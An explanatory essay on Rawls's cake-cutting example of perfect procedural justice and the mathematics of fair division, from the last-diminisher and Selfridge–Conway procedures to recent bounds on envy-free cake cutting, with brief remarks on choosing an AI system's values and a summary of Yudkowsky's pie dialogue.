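# Rawls's cake-cutting example and the conditions for perfect procedural justice

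## What does Rawls's cake example say?

In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1971) used the term "perfect procedural justice" for cases where there is a standard for the just outcome that is independent of the procedure, and a procedure sure to reach that outcome. His example is dividing a cake. One person cuts it and takes the last piece after everyone else has chosen. Since he wants as much cake as he can get, he cuts equal pieces.

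The example takes up only a few sentences of a long book in which Rawls (1921–2002) sought an alternative to utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best institutions are those that produce the greatest total or average satisfaction. His subject was the main institutions that assign rights and duties and determine how the benefits of cooperation are shared, which he called the basic structure of society. He argued that two principles should govern it. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged and go with positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity. The cake appears in section 14, where Rawls discusses the clause about opportunity, on page 74 of the 1999 revised edition and page 85 of the original. He reworked other parts of the section for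 the revised edition but left the wording of the cake passage unchanged.

### The passage step by step

Rawls starts with "a number of men" who are to divide a cake. The number does not affect the procedure. He assumes that the fair division is an equal one, and then asks which procedure, "if any", will produce it. The order matters because the men know what a fair result is before anyone proposes a way to reach it.

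Rawls's answer is to let one man, here called the divider, cut the cake and take the last piece after the others, the choosers, have picked. Rawls says the divider will cut equally under this choose-last rule because that secures him the largest share he can have. Suppose four people share a cake of 400 grams. If the divider cuts pieces of 130, 110, 90 and 70 grams, the choosers can be expected to take the three bigger ones and leave him 70. Equal pieces would have given him 100. The divider need not care about fairness, because wanting as much cake as possible is enough to make him cut equally.

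Rawls identifies two features that make this a case of perfect procedural justice. First, the men can define a criterion for a fair division "separately from and prior to the procedure". Second, it is possible to devise a procedure that is sure to give the result they want. Anybody with a kitchen scale could therefore check the division without having watched the cutting. The procedure is also dispensable, since a parent who weighed out four slices of 100 grams would have divided the cake just as fairly, with no rule about who picks when.

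### Trials and bets

Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice is the criminal trial. A court should declare the defendant guilty if and only if he committed the offence. This standard is as definite as equal slices of cake, and it is independent of the jury's verdict. Legal theorists can recommend the rules of evidence and ways of hearing a case that are most likely to establish the truth, within the limits set by the law's other aims, but Rawls thinks it impossible to design rules that always lead to the correct verdict. Judges and jurors can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent man or free a guilty one. Rawls attributes such miscarriages of justice to an unlucky combination of circumstances, not to anyone's fault.

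Pure procedural justice differs from both because it has no independent standard for the right result. Whatever results is just, provided that people have properly followed a fair procedure. Rawls's example is fair gambling, and he attaches conditions to it as he does to the cake: the bets have an expected gain of zero, the players enter them voluntarily, nobody cheats, "and so on". Suppose three players start with 20 dollars each. At the end, one may have all 60, or each may still have 20. Rawls counts every such distribution as equally fair, "or at least not unfair", so long as fair bets led to it.

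The players must actually place the bets, because any split of the 60 dollars could have come out of some series of fair gambles. If that possibility were enough, a thief who took the whole sum could defend himself by saying he might have won it. Rawls rejects this reasoning because it would permit almost any distribution. The outcome of the gambling is fair only if people carry out the fair procedure, whereas the parent with the scale can divide the cake fairly without using the cut-and-choose procedure.

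Perfect and pure procedural justice are easy to confuse. OpenStax's textbook *Business Ethics*, in a section titled "A Theory of Justice", calls the cake an example of "pure procedural justice". The same paragraph ends by saying that what matters is an independent standard of what is just and a procedure for implementing it. That describes perfect procedural justice, since a pure case has no independent standard. The mistake may come from the heading of section 14 of Rawls's book, "Fair Equality of Opportunity and Pure Procedural Justice".

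Whether the cake is a case of perfect or pure procedural justice affects how we judge a division. Suppose a clumsy divider tries to cut four equal slices, produces the uneven ones above, and takes the 70 grams that the others leave him. If the cake were a case of pure procedural justice, this division would be just because everyone followed the rule. On Rawls's account it is not fair, because the shares are unequal even though nobody cheated.

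### Why Rawls drew the distinction

Rawls introduced the cake and the trial to explain the gambling case. He wanted to treat distributive shares, meaning who ends up with how much, as a matter of pure procedural justice. Institutions would be arranged so that any distribution they produce, within certain limits, counts as just. This works only if society satisfies the principle of fair equality of opportunity. Otherwise the system of cooperation is not a fair procedure, and we cannot assume that the distribution it produces is just.

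For Rawls, if the basic structure is just, nobody has to take on the impossible task of tracking the "endless variety of circumstances" of particular people or judging each transaction in isolation. But the political constitution and the economic and social institutions must themselves be just, or there is no fair procedure to make the result fair. Similarly, the winnings of Rawls's gamblers are fair only if the game was.

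Dividing a cake is a poor model of what Rawls thinks a just society does. Later in section 14 he describes allocative justice, which is about sharing out a fixed stock of goods among particular people whose wants and needs are already known. These people did not produce the goods, do not already cooperate with one another, and have no prior claims. The men with the cake fit this description fairly well, since Rawls does not say who baked it, but citizens produce what they share and acquire claims to it under public rules. Rawls says there is no answer to the abstract question of whether one distribution of a given stock of things is better than another.

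A utilitarian thinks there is an independent standard for judging distributions. The best distribution is the one that yields the greatest net balance of satisfaction, however it came about. Institutions are then more or less reliable means to a known end, so Rawls says that for the utilitarian the basic structure is a case of imperfect procedural justice. He also classes a just constitution as imperfect procedural justice on his own theory, because the principles of justice supply a standard for good laws and no arrangement of parliaments and votes is certain to meet it.

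Rawls writes that perfect procedural justice is, "pretty clearly", "rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest". He does not argue for this, but the trial, which he discusses next, is good evidence for it, since trials matter a great deal and have a clear aim, yet still go wrong. He also does not say what usually prevents perfect procedural justice. Trials are not guaranteed to reach the right verdict. In the distribution of income, if he is right, there is no independent standard for individual shares that a procedure could meet.

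### Which conditions Rawls states

The choose-last rule gives equal shares only if several things are true of the men and the cake. Rawls acknowledges this. He mentions "certain assumptions", gives two of them, adds "and so on", and remarks that "we can ignore these details", leaving the others to the reader. The assumption that equal shares are fair is separate, because he makes it at the outset as part of the problem.

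| Condition | How Rawls treats it |
|---|---|
| The fair division is the equal one | Stipulates it before he asks for a procedure |
| The divider is able to cut equal pieces | Names it, then sets it aside as a detail |
| The divider wants as large a piece as he can get | Names it, then sets it aside as a detail |
| The choosers also want the largest piece on offer | Does not mention it; he ascribes the wish only to "the man selected" |
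| The choosers can tell which piece is largest | Does not mention it |
| Everyone values the cake by size alone, so that nobody prefers the slice with the cherry | Does not mention it |
| The good can be divided without losing its value | Does not mention it; a cake meets it |

Rawls could leave the lower rows unaddressed because he needed only one imaginable case in which there is a prior standard and a procedure sure to meet it, and he was free to assume whatever made that case work. His words "and so on" show that he did not consider his list complete. But anyone who wants to apply the rule to a real good and real people has to consider each row.

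Failures in different rows have different effects. If the divider's hand is unsteady, or he is on a diet and does not want a large piece, the men still know that the slices ought to be equal, but the procedure no longer guarantees that they will be. The case becomes one of imperfect procedural justice, like a trial, which may also reach the wrong result.

Suppose that the first row fails, because one of the men baked the cake and paid for the ingredients, and the others agree that he should have half. The rule still reliably produces equal shares, but that is now the wrong division. Or suppose the men cannot agree on any standard, and none of them can show that his own is right. If they treat the question as having no right answer, the best they can hope for is a fair procedure whose result they will all accept, which makes them more like the gamblers than like Rawls's men with the cake.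 The stipulation about equal shares is therefore more important than the other rows, because it sets the standard for a correct division, while they concern whether the procedure meets that standard.

### An old rule

Rawls did not present the rule as his own discovery. A footnote in the same paragraph cites chapter VI of Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965) for a general discussion of procedural justice. On fair division, it cites a few pages of *Games and Decisions* (1957), by R. D. Luce and Howard Raiffa, and "The Problem of Fair Division" (1948), an article in which the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus asks how to extend the familiar rule for two people to three or more. By 1971 there was already a literature on the "technicalities" that Rawls put aside.

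The version for two people, in which one cuts and the other chooses, is far older. Macmillan's mathematics textbook chapter *Divide-and-Choose* traces it to Genesis 13, where Abram (later Abraham) settles a land dispute by proposing a division and letting Lot pick his side first. Brams (2014) reads the story the same way in *Dividing the indivisible*.

Macmillan's other ancient case is the division of an ox between Prometheus and Zeus. In Hesiod's *Theogony*, Prometheus covered the good meat with the animal's paunch and dressed up the bare bones to deceive Zeus. A divider who can disguise the pieces has no reason to make them equal, so the table includes the choosers' ability to tell which piece is largest.

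The English political writer James Harrington applied the rule to government in *Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656). In his example, two girls share a cake by having one divide it and the other choose. The divider cuts equally, because otherwise she loses the better piece. Harrington believed that this was "the whole mystery of a commonwealth". A senate of the wiser citizens should divide, by debating and proposing, and an assembly representing the people should choose, by deciding on the proposals. He compared a single council with both powers to a girl who cuts the cake and also picks first, and who might as well keep all of it. He claimed that the right system of government could make the common interest prevail as surely as the girls' rule produces equal shares. Three centuries later, Rawls doubted that such certainty was possible in cases of much practical interest.

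### Choosing an AI system's values

Harrington's hope has a modern counterpart in what one can call a value-choice procedure, meaning any process that settles which values or rules an AI system is to follow. A company may draft a document, a public body may consult citizens, or people may vote. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drafts and publishes what it calls a constitution and trains the models to act on the values in it. Someone might want such a procedure to be perfect in Rawls's sense because the people who draft an AI's values have their own interests, including commercial ones, and outsiders cannot easily inspect their motives. In the cake example, the divider's self-interest does no harm because it leads him to cut equal slices. If there were an independent standard for the right values, and a procedure sure to meet it even when the drafters thought only of themselves,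 the public would not need to trust them. It could also check the finished document against the standard, much as the men could weigh their slices. Under a pure procedure there would be no independent standard to check the document against, and under an imperfect one a mistake could reach everyone who uses the system.

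## When does choosing last lead to a fair division?

Rawls asserts without proof that a divider who takes the last piece will cut equal pieces. The proof is short for a cake that everyone values by size alone. When three or more people have different tastes, the choose-last rule can leave someone with far less than a fair share, even if the divider is selfish, careful and honest. Other procedures still work in that case. They come from the theory of fair division, the branch of mathematics that grew out of the Steinhaus article in Rawls's footnote.

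### A cake that everyone values by size

Suppose n people share a cake of size 1. The divider cuts it into n pieces of sizes s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ. The other n − 1 people pick one piece each, and the divider keeps the remaining one.

The last person to choose before the divider has two pieces left to pick from, so he takes the larger and leaves the smaller for the divider. The person before him picks from three pieces and takes the largest, since later choices can't affect his share. The same reasoning applies to every earlier chooser. The pieces are therefore taken in order of size, largest first, and the divider always gets the smallest, sₙ.

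All n pieces are at least as large as sₙ, and together they make up the whole cake, so sₙ is at most 1/n. It equals 1/n only if every piece has that size, because a single larger piece would push the total above 1. A divider who wants as much cake as possible must therefore cut n equal pieces.

The cutter, who chooses last, cuts equally to maximise the smallest share he could receive. If n people share the cake, any unequal cut produces at least one piece smaller than 1/n, and he may end up with it. With equal pieces he is sure of 1/n, even if the others choose at random or conspire against him.

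But the divider's reason for cutting equally depends on the choosers wanting the largest piece. If he knows that his three guests will politely take the smallest slices, he can cut the cake into 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent and keep the 40. The conditions therefore include the choosers' wish for the largest piece. Laboratory experiments can test whether real dividers reason this way.

### Why a third person matters

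With two people, the chooser can always get at least half the cake by taking the larger piece, because the two pieces add up to the whole. This holds whether the divider cuts unevenly out of spite or by accident. If he cuts the cake 70/30, for example, the chooser takes the 70 percent piece. The divider can also protect himself by cutting the cake into equal halves, since he then gets half whichever piece the chooser takes.

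A third person changes this. Call the divider Dan, the first chooser Ben and the second chooser Carl, and suppose Dan cuts the cake 40/31/29. Ben takes 40 per cent, Carl takes 31 and Dan is left with 29. Dan could have secured a third by cutting equally, but Carl gets less than a third even though he followed the rule and took the larger remaining piece. Ben can always get at least a third, since the largest of n pieces is never smaller than 1/n of the cake. Carl has no such guarantee, and a cut of 98/1/1 would leave him with 1 per cent.

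If Dan is greedy and competent, he will not leave Carl with less than a third, because his own piece would then be at least as small. In Harrington's example of two girls, the chooser gets at least half regardless of the divider's motives or skill. But in Rawls's example, with "a number of men", everyone who picks between the first chooser and the divider depends on the divider's motives, his skill, and his agreement with them about which pieces are small.

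### When tastes differ

Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues (2026) note in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents* that people dividing land or time may value shares of equal size differently, because a location or hour can suit some people better than others. Fair-division theorists therefore give each person their own measure of value. The whole cake usually has value 1 for everyone, and the values of separate pieces add up. No single point has any value, so a person can cut a piece in any proportion by their own measure.

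Suppose Dan cuts a cake into three slabs of equal weight, one of which has nearly all the icing. Dan cares only about weight, so he values each slab at a third of the cake. Ben and Carl want the icing, and both value the slabs at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Ben takes the iced slab, worth 0.8 to him. Carl takes a plain one, worth only 0.1 to him, and Dan gets the last slab, worth a third by his own measure. Dan wanted the largest piece he could get and cut precisely by that measure, so the assumptions that Rawls names hold. Dan lost nothing by leaving Carl with less than a third, because they disagree about which slabs are small.

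If the three men still regard equal weight as the standard, the division is fair. But few people would accept that Carl's share is fair merely because it weighs as much as the others, and theorists use two other standards that take tastes into account. A division is proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of the whole by his own valuation. It is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to his own. Dan's division meets neither standard, since Carl values his own share at 0.1 and Ben's at 0.8.

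An envy-free division of the whole cake is always proportional. If Carl values no share more than his own, then his own is worth at least the average of the n shares, which is 1/n of the cake's value to him. With two people, a proportional division is also always envy-free, because a person who has at least half cannot prefer the rest. With three, it may not be, because someone can value his own share at 0.35 of the cake and a neighbour's at 0.6.

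Proportionality and envy-freeness are both independent standards in Rawls's sense, but weighing the slices isn't enough to check whether a division meets them, because only each participant knows how much they value different parts of the cake, such as the icing. Perfect procedural justice is still possible if some procedure is sure to produce a proportional or an envy-free division whatever the participants' tastes.

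### The last-diminisher procedure

For proportional division, such a procedure has existed since the 1940s. Brandl and Mackenzie (2026), in *Dividing a Cake for the Irrationally Entitled*, credit Steinhaus's 1948 article with two methods. Steinhaus devised one for three people, and his fellow Polish mathematicians Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster devised one for any number. The Banach–Knaster method, now called last diminisher, works as follows.

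1. One person marks off a piece that he values at exactly 1/n of the cake.
2. The others inspect it in turn. Anyone who thinks it is worth more than 1/n trims it until it is worth exactly 1/n to him, and the trimmings go back to the rest of the cake. Anyone who thinks it is worth 1/n or less lets it pass.
3. The last person to trim the piece takes it and leaves. If nobody has trimmed it, it goes to the person who marked it off.
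4. The remaining people repeat the process with the remaining cake. When only two are left, one cuts and the other chooses.

The person who leaves values his piece at exactly 1/n, since he was the last to set its size. Nobody else values it at more than 1/n. Those who inspected it after the final trim chose not to trim it, and those who handled it earlier valued it at 1/n or less before it was trimmed further. So each of the n − 1 people who stay values the remaining cake at (n − 1)/n or more. If each of them gets at least 1/(n − 1) of it by his own valuation, he has at least 1/n of the original cake. The same argument applies in every later round, down to the last two people.

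In the example with the icing, Dan might offer the iced slab as his third. Ben values it at 0.8 of the cake, so he trims it until it is worth a third to him, leaving five-twelfths of the slab if the icing is evenly spread. Carl has the same tastes and doesn't trim it further, so Ben takes it. The rest of the cake is worth two-thirds to Carl and about 0.86 to Dan. If one of them cuts it and the other chooses, Carl can get at least a third and Dan at least 0.43.

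Carl no longer needs to rely on Dan. Anyone who follows the steps gets his 1/n share even if all the others are incompetent or are working together to harm him, and anyone who departs from the steps loses only his own guarantee. For three or more people, the choose-last rule gives that guarantee only to the first chooser and the divider.

The procedure is slow for large groups. Theorists measure the work by counting the questions a mediator must ask the participants, such as "where would you cut to get a fifth?" In a version that Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier described in 1961, a knife moves across the cake and the first person to call out gets the part it has passed over. A mediator can imitate this with n(n + 1)/2 questions, or 36 for eight people. Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a faster method in 1984. Each of the eight people marks the point that halves the cake for him, and the mediator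 cuts between the fourth mark and the fifth. The four people with marks on the left share the left part, which each of them values at half or more, and the other four share the right. After two more rounds, and 24 questions in total, each person has a piece worth at least an eighth to him. Brandl and Mackenzie note that Jeff Edmonds and Kirk Pruhs later proved this method optimal, up to a constant factor.

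A proportional division can still cause resentment. Suppose that after Ben has gone, Dan cuts the remaining cake into two parts that he values equally, and one of them happens to contain all the icing that Ben trimmed off, along with some of the plain cake. Carl takes that part, which he values at about 0.54. Ben has the same tastes as Carl, so he also values that part at about 0.54, while he values his own at a third. He got the share that the procedure guarantees, but he would rather have Carl's.

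### A divider who knows the chooser's taste

Suppose now that Dan shares a cake with Carl alone, and that it is half chocolate and half vanilla. Dan values the two halves equally, but Carl wants only chocolate. If Dan does not know this, he does best to cut two pieces that each contain half of each flavour. Quanta Magazine's *All Is Not Fair in Cake-Cutting and Math* explains why in a similar case, where a cutter who loves chocolate would risk losing all of it to the other person if she separated the flavours.

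If Dan does know, he can put 51 per cent of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Carl values the pieces at 0.51 and 0.49, so he takes the first. Dan keeps 49 per cent of the chocolate, worth 0.245 to him, and all the vanilla, worth 0.5, for a total of 0.745. By putting closer to 50 per cent of the chocolate in the first piece, he can get as close to 0.75 as he likes.

The result is proportional and envy-free, since Carl has more than half by his own measure and would not swap. By weight, Carl gets 25.5 per cent of the cake and Dan gets 74.5 per cent, so the division fails Rawls's standard of equal shares. Carl is also slightly better off than if Dan had known nothing, because an even mixture would have given him exactly half of the chocolate. Dan used his knowledge to create a surplus and kept nearly all of it. Quanta Magazine calls a division "equitable" when everyone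 puts the same value on his own share. Giving Carl two-thirds of the chocolate would achieve this, because both would then value their shares at two-thirds of the whole.

Which role is better therefore depends on what the divider knows about the chooser's tastes. A divider who knows nothing about them gets exactly half by his own measure, while the chooser may value one piece at 0.75 of the whole cake. If the divider does know them, most of the benefit goes to him instead.

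Brânzei and Phillips (2026), in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, study how a divider can acquire this knowledge. In their paper, a divider's Stackelberg value is the most she can secure when she is informed. The term comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm moves first. Their divider, Alice, and chooser, Bob, share an identical new cake in every round, as two people might split shifts or computing time each day. Alice does not know Bob's tastes at first, but every choice he makes reveals something about them.

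If Bob always takes the piece he prefers and Alice may make some fixed number of cuts, her total shortfall from the Stackelberg value grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so her average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If she may divide the cake into pieces of any shape, there are so many possible divisions that she learns too little from Bob's choices, and her loss per round falls extremely slowly. Bob can also resist by sometimes taking the piece he likes less. With two cuts, he can make Alice's total shortfall grow as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds while giving up only a small fixed amount of cake over the whole game. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, her shortfall would be 10,000 cakes instead of 1,000.

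With three people, everyone can benefit if the cutter knows what the others want. If Dan had known that Ben and Carl wanted icing, greed would have been reason enough for him to cut the iced slab in half and leave the two plain slabs together as the third piece. Ben and Carl would each have taken an iced half, worth 0.4 to them, and Dan would have kept two-thirds of the cake by weight.

### Envy-free division for three people

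Dan can rarely count on such information, so theorists looked for a procedure that prevents envy without it. The physicist George Gamow and the mathematician Marvin Stern posed the problem in a 1958 book. The mathematician John Selfridge solved it for three people around 1960. John Conway, also a mathematician, later found the same solution independently, but neither man published it.

The Selfridge–Conway procedure starts like the choose-last rule. Dan cuts the cake into three pieces that he values equally. If Ben likes one piece best, he trims it until he values it the same as his second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside. Carl then takes his favourite of the three pieces. Ben goes next, and he must take the trimmed piece if Carl has not. Dan takes the last piece.

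Nobody envies anyone at this stage. Carl picked first. Ben had two pieces tied as his favorites, and Carl could take only one of them. Dan has an untrimmed piece, which is worth a third to him, and he values the other two at a third or less.

The men still have to divide the trimmings. Suppose Ben has the trimmed piece. (If Carl has it, he and Ben swap roles.) Carl cuts the trimmings into three parts that he values equally, and the men pick in the order Ben, Dan, Carl. Ben picks first and Carl values the parts equally, so neither envies anyone's share of the trimmings. Dan picks before Carl, so he has no reason to envy him. Dan picks after Ben but cannot envy him either, because the trimmed piece and all the trimmings together make up only one of Dan's original thirds, and Dan already has a whole third. The procedure takes at most five cuts.

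With the iced cake, Ben trims seven-eighths off the iced slab, so that the rest is worth 0.1 to him, the same as each plain slab. Suppose Carl takes a plain slab, Ben takes the trimmed slab and Dan takes the other plain slab. Carl then cuts the trimmings into three equal strips. The table compares the value each man puts on his own share under this procedure and the earlier ones.

| Procedure | Ben | Carl | Dan | Who envies whom |
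|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose-last rule, Dan ignorant of the others' tastes | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.33 | Carl envies Ben |
| Last diminisher | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.43 | Ben envies Carl |
| Selfridge–Conway | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.43 | Nobody |
| Choose-last rule, Dan informed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 | Nobody |

All three men do better under the informed Dan than under Selfridge–Conway, which gives Dan some of the icing that he does not care about. An envy-free division can therefore be wasteful. According to Quanta Magazine, with more than two people it is sometimes impossible to find a division that is envy-free, equitable and efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. People then have to decide which kind of fairness they want, and they cannot settle that by mathematics.

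### Four people or more

It took decades to find an envy-free method for more than three people. The main difficulty is leftover cake. Giving everyone nothing is envy-free, and so is giving everyone a little in the right way, but someone has to get the rest. In the three-person method, Dan would not envy Ben even if Ben took all the trimmings. Theorists now say that Dan dominates Ben. One person dominates another if he prefers his own share to the other's by at least as much as he values all the remaining cake. Once everyone in one group dominates everyone in another, the first group can leave with their shares, and the second can divide the remaining cake among themselves as a smaller problem of the same kind.

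Steven Brams and Alan Taylor used this idea in 1995 for a procedure that works for any number of people. It always ends, but nobody can say in advance how many steps it will take, because that depends on the participants' tastes as well as their number. Advantages can be very small, and the procedure has to shrink the remaining cake until its value falls below them.

*Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) illustrates the work involved. In a standard subroutine, a person called Alice cuts the remaining cake into n parts she values equally. The subroutine hands out at least two of them whole, one to Alice, so by her valuation at most (n − 2)/n of that cake is left. With five people, that is three-fifths. She may need 28 rounds to bring the remainder below a millionth of the cake, and her advantage could be smaller than a millionth, or than any other positive number fixed in advance.

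Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie overcame this obstacle in 2016 with an envy-free procedure whose number of questions has an upper limit that depends only on n. The procedure uses the two types of question in the Robertson–Webb model, which ask how much a person values a given piece of cake and where they would cut to get a piece of a given value. The limit is a tower of six n's (n to the power of n to the power of n, and so on), which is far too large for the procedure to be practical. A tower of only three 3s is already about 7.6 trillion. Ariel Procaccia had shown in 2009 that every envy-free procedure needs at least on the order of n² questions, which left an enormous gap between the two bounds.

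For ten years the only general improvement was by Sokolov, in a 2023 Russian manuscript. Then several results appeared within about three months of 2026. In September, Ye and Bai showed how to avoid most of the shrinking. When Alice's advantage over some piece is tiny, they add a little cake to that piece so that she will accept it in exchange for her own. When the advantage is large, a modest number of rounds makes the remainder small by comparison. Their method still needs many steps to trim pieces so that nobody envies anybody, which makes the total number of steps exponential.

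*Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, October 2026) uses random sampling to find pieces of cake that compensate people who would otherwise feel envy. The procedure ends with probability one and never returns a division that causes envy. The number of questions is random, but its average is at most a fixed power of n, the number of people. *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, November 2026) lowered that power.

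Also in November, Aziz (2026), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, reached a polynomial limit without randomness, so it holds in every case, not just on average. Earlier procedures found the right trims by searching through the possible orders of people and pieces. With ten people, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign the pieces. Aziz treats every assignment as a candidate, calculates an upper estimate of what each person's share is worth to them under each one, and takes the median estimate for each person. A test then either confirms that the medians are the true values or identifies a person whose median is too low, which rules out at least half of the candidates. About 22 halvings are enough for ten people.

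| Work | Limit on the number of questions for n people |
|---|---|
| Brams and Taylor, 1995 | None, though the procedure always ends |
| Aziz and Mackenzie, 2016 | A tower of six n's |
| Sokolov, 2023 | About n to the power 8n² |
| Ye and Bai, September 2026 | 2ⁿ times a power of n |
| Mackenzie and Suzuki, October 2026 | About n³⁰ on average |
| Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, November 2026 | About n¹² log n on average |
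| Aziz, November 2026 | About n⁶ log n in every case |

These limits omit constant factors, which can be large, so they show how the number of questions grows with the group, not how many a particular group will face. Aziz also reports that Mackenzie and Suzuki lowered their average to about n⁵ in a research note of 12 November. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi have proved that the number of questions cannot fall below the order of n², even for procedures that use chance and sometimes fail. They imagine people who value the whole cake evenly, except that one of them secretly puts extra value on a narrow strip. Unless that person gets the strip, he will envy whoever does. A question reveals the secret only if it goes to him and touches the right stretch of cake, which happens with a chance of at most about 2/n².

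The new results are preprints, and there is reason for caution. Ye and Bai had to repair a gap in their first version. Psomas (2026), in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, recalls that two researchers found a counterexample with five people to an early version of the 2016 procedure, which Aziz and Mackenzie then revised. He knows of no error in the revised version, but says few specialists understand it and adds, "I do not understand it myself". As of October 2026, he knew of no other procedure with a deadline for any number of people that had passed peer review.

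Psomas therefore set out to find a procedure he could teach in one lecture. AI models generated the first versions of his proofs, and he checked every line and rewrote most of them. His limit is worse than Ye and Bai's, but the proof takes only a few pages. For three people, the limit is about 5.2 billion questions, while Selfridge–Conway needs at most five cuts. Aziz sought reliability in a different way, by releasing a proof of a slightly weaker limit, n⁷ log n, written for the proof-checking program Lean.

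All of these procedures assume that people answer truthfully. A lie looks the same as an honest answer from someone with different tastes, so an honest participant still envies no one else's share, whatever the others say. But a liar who knows the others' tastes may gain, like Dan with his 51 per cent of the chocolate.

### Where no procedure has a deadline

Any one of three changes to the problem makes every procedure of this kind fail. One concerns unequal claims, as when the man who baked the cake is to have half of it. If two others are to have a quarter each, a mediator can treat the baker as two people with identical tastes and divide the cake four ways. This works whenever the claims are fractions, although Brandl and Mackenzie show that the number of questions must grow without limit as the lowest common denominator of the claims rises.

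This method fails when the claims are irrational numbers. In one example, a will says that the child's share of some land must equal the ratio of the grandchild's share to the child's, which gives the child about 61.8 per cent. Some procedures for this case always finish, but none has a fixed limit on the number of questions it may need, whereas a cake can be divided without envy within such a limit even among a million people.

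Farhadi and Hajiaghayi consider another change, in which the cake has good and bad parts and one person may want a part that another wants to avoid. For three or more people, no procedure can keep the average number of questions below a limit that depends only on the size of the group, even if it is allowed a fixed amount of envy or a fixed chance of failure. This result concerns the information a mediator needs, not whether fair divisions exist. The problem does not arise with Rawls's cake because nobody wants less of it.

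The last change is that each person insists on a single uninterrupted piece, as he might with land. The choose-last rule gives everyone one slice, but most of the procedures above may give a person several scraps from different parts of the cake. For any number of people with ordinary tastes, an envy-free division into single pieces always exists. Yet Walter Stromquist proved in 2008 that for three or more people, no procedure using a finite number of Robertson–Webb questions can always find one. A mediator limited to such procedures therefore faces a case of imperfect procedural justice, like Rawls's trial.

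A mediator can use the procedure of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues to give each of five people a single piece with at most a tiny amount of envy, provided that small shifts of a cut change the value of a piece only slightly. Reducing the permitted envy from a thousandth to a millionth takes about eight times as many questions. For seven or more people, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues report a proof by Mackenzie and Suzuki that the number of questions must grow much faster, as some power of the precision required.

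## Where does the equal-shares standard come from, and is there one for an AI's values?

Every procedure in the theory of fair division starts from a standard that somebody has already chosen. The last-diminisher procedure produces proportional shares and the Selfridge–Conway procedure produces envy-free ones, but neither shows that people ought to want such shares. Likewise, when the divider must choose last, the men end up with equal pieces because he is greedy, which doesn't show that equal pieces are fair.

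The rule can be changed slightly to give unequal shares. Suppose again that the baker is to have half the cake and two others are to share the rest. One of those two cuts the cake into four pieces. The baker picks two, the third man picks one, and the divider keeps the last. The divider still gets the smallest piece, so he cuts four equal quarters and the baker gets his half. The incentive works as well for this split as it does for thirds, so the men must decide what division is fair before they know which version of the rule to use. They can't justify thirds by pointing to the rule that produces them, since an equally good rule produces a different split.

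### Why equal shares?

The usual argument for equal shares is that the men do not differ in any way that matters. Giving one of them more requires a reason that applies to him and not to the others. When nobody baked the cake, bought it or was promised any of it, and all are equally hungry, there is no such reason. An equal division is also the only one that would stay the same if the men swapped places.

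Rawls assumes equality in the cake passage without giving this argument. Three pages later, in his account of allocative justice, he says that since nobody has a prior claim on the goods, it is natural to share them out according to desires and needs, or even to maximise the net balance of satisfaction. Justice then "becomes a kind of efficiency, unless equality is preferred". So the lack of prior claims defeats the baker's reason for a bigger slice, but it doesn't defeat a hungrier man's reason for one.

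If all the men are equally hungry, a utilitarian aiming at efficiency would cut the cake the same way as an egalitarian. Suppose that each extra gram gives a man slightly less pleasure than the one before. Moving grams from larger slices to smaller ones then raises the total pleasure until the slices are equal.

Equal shares no longer give the greatest total satisfaction once one of the men is hungrier. Let three men have shares x, y and z, and let each man's satisfaction grow with the logarithm of his share, a common way to model pleasure that tails off. If the third man is so hungry that his satisfaction counts double, the total is log x + log y + 2 log z, which is greatest when he has half the cake and the others have a quarter each. Dividing the cake into thirds would give the group less satisfaction, and anyone who defends equal shares has to explain why that loss is acceptable.

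One practical defence of equal shares is that hunger is hard to see and easy to exaggerate. Under the same formula, a man who convinced the others that his hunger counted triple would get three-fifths of the cake. If shares are equal, nobody gains by exaggerating, and the men only have to count heads. Rawls ends section 14 by recommending "clear and simple principles", though he has social institutions in mind. But on this defence, need would matter if the men could measure it. A moral defence is that each man has an equal claim to the cake, and that his claim does not weaken because somebody else would enjoy the cake more.

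### The pie in the forest

*The Bedrock of Fairness* (Yudkowsky 2008) is a dialogue about three people who cannot agree on a standard of fairness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, was then working on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that would be good for humanity. Xannon, Yancy and Zaire find a blueberry pie in a forest clearing and agree to divide it fairly. Yancy takes this to mean a third each. Zaire says the fair division is half for him and a quarter for each of the others, because he is hungry.

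Xannon tries to settle the dispute fairly by averaging everyone's proposals with equal weight, which would give Zaire 14/36 of the pie and the others 11/36 each. Zaire objects that there are only two theories of fairness, and that equal thirds should not count twice just because two people believe in it. Averaging the two theories would give him 15/36. He adds that he considers his own theory a hundred times as good as theirs, and weighting the theories accordingly would give him almost exactly half. The division therefore depends on how the opinions are combined, which Xannon and Zaire also disagree about.

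Yancy complains that thirds already take account of what Zaire wants, so averaging counts his wishes again and rewards him for being selfish. The arithmetic supports this, since demanding the whole pie would have given Zaire an average of 20/36, more than the half he actually asked for. A commenter on the dialogue suggested that the others could raise their demands to match Zaire's, which would return the average to a third each.

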